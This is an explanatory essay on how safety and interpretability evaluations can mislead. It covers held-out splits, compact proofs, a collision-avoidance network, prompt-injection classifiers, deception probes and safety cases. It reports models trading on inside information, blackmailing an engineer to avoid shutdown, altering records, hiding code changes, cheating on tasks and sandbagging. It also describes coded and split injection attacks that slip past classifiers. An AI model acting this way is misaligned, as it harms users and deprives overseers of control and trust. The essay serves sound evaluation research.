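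The procedure a network has learned matters when the network has to do something beyond the tested pairs, such as learn subtraction, or when its weights change. In one of Janati and colleagues' runs, ten more training steps lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 100 to 19 percent. An exhaustive test therefore has to be repeated after any further training.

### Compact proofs

Exhaustive tests need much more computation as inputs get longer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to guarantee a model's performance with less computation. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

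Inspection suggested that the networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used this structure to calculate a minimum accuracy without running every input. In one proof, they checked sequences with at most three different numbers and used them to bound the result for the rest. They assumed the worst case wherever the explanation didn't account for part of the network's activity.

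| Method | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Proof using the network's main parts | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The 95.3 percent guarantee takes about four million times less computation than running every input, but is much weaker. It allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks gave about 13,000 on average. The shorter proof gives an even weaker guarantee because the small unexplained effects in different parts of the network might all push towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of worst cases the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

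The proof saves more computation as the input gets longer. According to the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation for the exhaustive test by about 170 billion, but for the proof of 95.3 percent accuracy by only about six. The guaranteed accuracy might also change, so the smaller amount of computation doesn't by itself show that the method would remain useful.

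The bound holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the network, because a bad explanation makes the bound low, not false. With the Fourier filter, a wrong explanation could still get a perfect score. A high bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence that the explanation captures something real about the network, though it doesn't rule out other descriptions that would do as well.

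### Internal checks on a database model

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that evaluations should check a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They fine-tuned two copies of a 33-million-parameter language model on TinySQL, a set of simple English requests and matching database queries. One copy also received the schema, a statement that names the table and its column. The requests use synonyms of the real names, so the schema should be necessary for writing the correct query. For example, for the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema names a table `backup` with a column `website`, and the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`.

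| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model without the schema still got 93.5 percent of the names right on held-out requests. It could do this only by learning which names usually go with which words, such as `website` with "url". So a model can score well on held-out requests without learning the intended procedure, and the synonyms did not make the schema necessary.

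Habibi and colleagues then ran both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

- Changing the word had a large enough effect on which answer the model preferred.
- Copying the internal activity at that word from the original prompt into the altered one restored at least 90 percent of the original preference.
- The layer where this worked best across all the pairs also worked for this one.

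The model trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other model on 59. Habibi and colleagues contrast this 17-point gap with the gap of about 5 points in the accuracy of names, and conclude that internal checks distinguish the models better.

The evidence is weaker than that. The ordinary test gives a 22-point gap on whole queries, which is larger than the gap in the internal checks. More seriously, the checks are supposed to detect a mechanism for using the schema, yet a model trained without one passed 59 times out of 100. A single pass is only about 1.3 times as likely from the model trained with the schema, so it is weak evidence of which model produced it. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about 4 to 30 points. The models probably differ, but we couldn't classify a third model that passed 68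 times.

The last two conditions may also add little to the first. The two prompts differ by only one word, so copying the activity at that word in an early layer nearly restores the original word. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89 percent of the passes by the model trained with the schema. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives the average difference in sensitivity between the models as 1.23 in its text and 0.93 in a table.

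Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration on tasks where the mechanism is known. The model without the schema could already serve as a control, like Janati and colleagues' lookup table, and it should nearly always fail a good check. A split by column name would be a simpler test. If the test schemas name their columns with ordinary words that were never column names in training, a model that reads the schema can copy them, but one that relies on learned associations will have none for those names.

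## Safety evaluations with few possible inputs

In some safety evaluations, as in modular addition, an evaluator can list every input. For example, a test template may have a few slots with a few options each, a permission rule may cover a fixed set of roles and tools, or a controller may receive only coarse sensor readings. Other evaluations have few inputs because researchers have published only a handful of scenarios for some kind of misbehaviour, and later tests reuse them. In these cases, the model may face many situations that the tests don't include.

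### A permission rule with 240 cases

Suppose a company uses a model to decide who may access data. Each request comes from one of 5 roles, uses one of 6 tools, concerns one of 4 classes of data, and either has a supervisor's approval or doesn't. That makes 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 240 cases. Visitors, contractors, engineers, managers and security officers have clearance levels 0 to 4, respectively. Internal, confidential, restricted and secret data have sensitivity levels 1 to 4, respectively. Whatever the tool, the policy grants a request if the clearance is at least as high as the sensitivity, or if it is one level lower and a supervisor has approved.

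A lookup table with 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 rows reproduces this policy without using levels at all. Each row covers six cases, one for each tool. If the experimenter holds out a random 20 percent of the cases, a row is missing from training only when all six of its cases are among the 48 in the test. The chance that this happens to any of the 40 rows is about

$$40\times\frac{48}{240}\times\frac{47}{239}\times\frac{46}{238}\times\frac{45}{237}\times\frac{44}{236}\times\frac{43}{235}\approx 0.002$$

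The table therefore gets a perfect score on about 99.8 percent of random splits. Other splits give different results.

| Held out | Test cases | Test cases for which the table has no entry |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20 percent | 48 | almost always 0 |
| One tool | 40 | 0 |
| One role | 48 | 48 |
| One data class | 60 | 60 |
| One role's requests for one data class | 12 | 12 |

Holding out a tool would detect a model that has stored every training case separately, but the 40-row table would still pass because it ignores the tool. If a role is held out instead, the table has no entries for that role. It could still get 18 of the engineers' 48 cases right if the model refuses whenever it has no entry.

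Even a model that has learned the rule may fail on a new role unless the prompt states the role's clearance. Holding out a pair avoids this problem if the remaining cases determine the answer. For example, engineers' requests for restricted data can be held out because engineers in training always get confidential data and never get secret data, which under this kind of policy means they need approval for restricted data. Security officers' requests for secret data would be a poor choice because the officers' other requests fit a clearance of either 3 or 4.

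Testing on chains of requests is a kind of length split. Suppose the policy also says that a summary has the same class as the file it came from. An agent might read a restricted file for an engineer, save a summary in a confidential folder, and then send it to a contractor. Judging the last request by the folder alone gives the wrong answer. There are 57,600 chains of two requests and about 13.8 million chains of three, and a model can score perfectly on the 240 single requests without being tested on any of these chains.

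If the company only wants to know whether the model handles those 240 requests correctly, it can run them all without a split. The splits become useful when the company plans to add a sixth role or let agents make several requests in a row.

### A collision-avoidance network

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System is a real system of this kind. It takes readings about another aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. For the version used by unmanned aircraft, engineers calculated scores for each action in advance and stored them in a table of about two gigabytes. The table was too large for practical flight hardware, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it.

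Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained two networks of this type, each with five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Real readings vary continuously, so nobody could test them all. Jia and Rinard therefore put a rounding step in front of the network, which moves each reading to the nearest value in the table. This leaves

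$$32\times 41\times 41\times 4\times 4=860{,}672$$

possible inputs. Running the larger network on every one took 0.87 seconds. A verification program that analyses a network's internal calculations needed 171 seconds to check a single safety requirement for the same network.

Running the network on all 860,672 inputs shows whether it meets any requirement of the form "in every situation of this kind, the network must give this advice". This check is exact for the network with its rounding step, including any small numerical errors, as long as the test uses the same software as the aircraft. The result holds whether the network learned some geometry or a compressed copy of the table, because the rounding step never passes the network an input that wasn't tested.

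Without the rounding step, a test on the same 860,672 points would leave the inputs between them unchecked. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations for the separate question of whether rounding is safe in flight.

The test also checks only the listed safety requirements, so a network can pass it while differing from the original table elsewhere. The larger network recommended the same action as the table for 98.54 percent of the inputs and differed on about 12,600. The requirements can contain mistakes too. The paper first gives the turn required by one of them as "strong left" and later as "weak right".

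### Listing a language model's inputs

A language model could also judge the company's requests, but there are only 240 possible inputs if the company fixes the instructions, the wording of the template and everything else in the context, such as earlier messages. If employees can add a 20-word reason, using a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible reasons for each request.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, gave several models a scenario that tempts them to trade shares on inside information. Three models that never broke the law under one version of the prompt did so 70 to 88 percent of the time when only the phrasing or formatting changed. A perfect score with one template is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with another, even if both templates use the same 240 combinations.

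The number of runs needed also depends on how the system chooses words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the operator's software either takes the most probable word or draws one at random. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, another post on the insider-trading experiments, gives a temperature of 0.7. At that setting the same prompt can produce different answers, so one run shows only one of the possible answers to a case. If a case produces no failure in 100 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs per case without a failure, or 720,000 runs for all 240 cases. Always taking the most probable word avoids most of these runs, but the result then applies only to a system that does the same.

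The company could copy the rounding step by having a program read the role, tool, data class and approval from a form, insert them into a fixed prompt, and discard everything else. The model would then have only 240 possible inputs, so the company could save the 240 answers and use those instead of the model. People usually choose a language model because requests arrive as free text, which makes the inputs impossible to list.

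### Failures near a published prompt

A model's results on a small set of published scenarios can be consistent and still misleading. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, from the research foundation Aithos, reports tests with an insider-trading prompt that researchers first released in November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

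Alibaba's Qwen 3 made the trade about 31 percent of the time on the published prompt and at similar rates on variants of similar length, but rarely on the much longer variants and almost never on the much shorter ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 made the trade more than 85 percent of the time on the published prompt and refused reliably only on the much shorter variants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time on every variant.

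Aithos suspects that the published prompt contaminated the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, making both models more likely to fail on it. Both models came out after the prompt was published, and contamination fits Llama 3.3's results fairly well, since its failure rate was highest on the exact text. It fits Qwen 3's results less well, because the published prompt didn't stand out from paraphrases of the same length, as it should have if the model had memorized it.

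Earlier models provide stronger evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. According to Aithos, the prompt should not have been in Claude Haiku 3's training data, but that model's failures also peaked near the published version. The way researchers choose scenarios could produce this pattern. The original team reported the scenario because GPT-4 often traded illegally in it, so the published prompt was probably unusually good at causing failures. Rewriting such a prompt will tend to make it less effective. A much shorter variant may also leave out some of the pressure to make the trade, even if it describes the same act.

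The effect of contamination may also fade during later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about AI systems taking harmful actions behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The experiment used a different model and different documents, so it doesn't show what happened to Llama 3.3.

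Contamination is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak. A better test would train two copies of one model, including the published prompt in the training data of only one, or compare a model's behaviour on the published prompt with its behaviour on new scenarios of similar length and pressure. Whatever the cause, results on the published prompt give a poor estimate of Qwen 3's behaviour on much shorter or longer versions. A test with only much shorter prompts would have missed all of the model's failures.

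### Classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

Many companies put a classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests and prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in a message or document to take control of the model. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, used templates to build most of a dataset for such a classifier. Most prompts combine one of 12 tasks with one of 48 short documents and add a harmless or malicious instruction. A classifier trained on this data scored 100 percent on a random split. It scored 75.5 percent on a second test that included three kinds of attack absent from training. Labeling every prompt in that test malicious would have scored 66 percent.

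The two tests also contain different attacks, so the split alone doesn't explain the gap, and the per-category results are more informative. The classifier caught every attack of the familiar kinds, even with new documents and wordings. It caught 88 percent of attacks that divide an instruction between two variables, but only 18 percent of those written in a code such as base64 or in reversed text.

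Akhi then added 24 examples of coded and divided attacks to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining coded and divided attacks, together with the harmless prompts, rose from 66.7 to 96.5 percent. It stayed high even when the test attacks used codes and phrases that were not in the 24 examples. This looks like good evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise the malicious instructions.

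A further test included harmless instructions in the same forms.

| Prompts in new coded forms | Without the 24 examples | With the 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction, correctly flagged | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless instruction, correctly passed | 92.0% | 9.3% |

The classifier had mostly learned to treat coded text as an attack. This rule fits the training data, which has no harmless coded prompts, and a test made only of coded attacks could not have exposed it. An evaluation that holds out a category of attacks therefore also needs harmless inputs of the same form.

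Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem with probes that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary ones. The probes scored over 98 percent on a random 20 percent of the same data. One probe of Llama 3.1 8B had 99.5 percent accuracy on the random split but caught only 29 percent of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

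Wang and colleagues tested what the probes detected by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on the original AdvBench requests correctly classified only 21 percent of these versions as harmless, but 96 percent after the researchers rephrased them. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on random splits. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset.

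Training on more datasets helps, but not equally for every held-out dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes of the same Llama model on 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. AUROC fell from .996 with ordinary cross-validation to .912 when one dataset was held out at a time. When each was held out, the probe caught 91 percent of requests in AdvBench but only 43 percent of those in HarmBench.

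AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar requests, so holding out only one of them leaves close relatives of its requests in training. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. Accuracy on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, changed by only one point when the same split was used. What to hold out therefore depends on which datasets are alike, just as it depends on which proteins are related in protein data.

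Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only ordinary prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal activity 96.6 percent of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the probe's overall score, so he does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

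### Deception detectors and safety training

Researchers have also built probes to detect when a model is being deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several on pairs of conversations in which the instructions describe the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The assistant's unfinished answer is identical in both, and the probes use only the model's activations on those words. On held-out facts in the same format, AUROC reached 1.000. On two other sets of deceptive scenarios combined, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.722 because it did well on one set and poorly on the other.

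A probe can score perfectly in the original format by detecting which instruction the model received, since each pair differs only in that, without detecting a general sign of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) started from role-playing scenarios instead. Its baseline probe scored .874 and .706 on two insider-trading tests but .606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A single average for "new scenarios" would hide most of that variation.

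Some detectors do generalize to new inputs. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one set of questions and tested it on others, with AUROC mostly between .72 and .88. The hallucination detector that blanks out words did about as well on new scientists in ScientistQA as on familiar ones.

The problem also arises in safety training. In 2025 Anthropic published scenarios in which AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on three such tests. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well lowered the rate to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1 percent with more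 of this data.

This training reduced misbehaviour in situations close to the training scenarios, but not on a separate, broader set of automated assessments. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the original tests from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. The model trained on these also did better on the broader assessments. Its low rate on the original tests is better evidence of a general change, because the training conversations look so little like those tests.

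After progress on the original blackmail scenarios, Anthropic found other failures in new simulated settings, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change. So a model that passes every published scenario can still fail in a new one.

### Coverage claims and procedure claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence into families, including tests, studies of a model's mechanism and formal proofs. An exhaustive test can do the work of a proof, but only for a coverage claim, which says that the system gives an acceptable answer to every input on a list. That is enough for a safety case under four conditions:

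1. Something outside the model, such as the rounding step, prevents any other input from reaching it.
2. The evaluators know which answers are acceptable for every input on the list.
3. The system in use has the same weights, prompt and sampling rule as the one they tested.
4. Each answer depends only on the current input, or the list includes every relevant history.

The permission model meets these conditions if it receives only the four fields and judges each request on its own. It fails the first condition when the company adds a role, and the fourth when earlier requests matter. The company can then extend the list and test again, which is often the easiest solution. To rely on the model before retesting, the company needs a procedure claim, for example that the model compares clearance with sensitivity for any role whose level the prompt states.

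Claiming that the model has learned a procedure requires results it could not get by memorising the 40-row table. Success on several held-out pairs of role and data class would help, as would success on new roles whose levels are stated. Inspecting the model's internal activity could add evidence, if a control model that only memorises fails the same inspection.

Most safety cases for advanced models can't use a coverage claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence came largely from tests of the model's stealth and situational awareness.

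The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Nobody can list a system's possible inputs without knowing what the system includes, so the argument has to extend from tested tasks to untested ones. The reviewers concluded that tests of behaviour alone can't support such a claim when the stakes are this high. They also wanted the argument to specify what new behaviour would invalidate it, since developers deliberately improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.

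### The case for testing expected inputs

Some evaluators would argue that a safety evaluation need not show what procedure a model has learned. A model harms people through its outputs, so two models that give the same outputs in use are equally safe even if their procedures differ. On this view, evaluators should test a model on the inputs it will receive, and held-out categories are useful only if they resemble those inputs.

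Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give this view some support in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. This is close to a random split of real conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half and the method could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

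The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of 20 types. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that the developers had first seen in an earlier model. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. The conversations were realistic, but other parts of the model's input, such as tool results, may not have been.

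Testing on expected inputs gives a good estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter a problem, and a claim about the model's procedure adds little to that estimate. Such testing works less well when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a coded attack, and a classifier misses 82 percent of them, as Akhi's did before the extra training. These misses add only 0.008 percentage points to its error rate on ordinary traffic. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can send only coded attacks, and 82 percent will get through.
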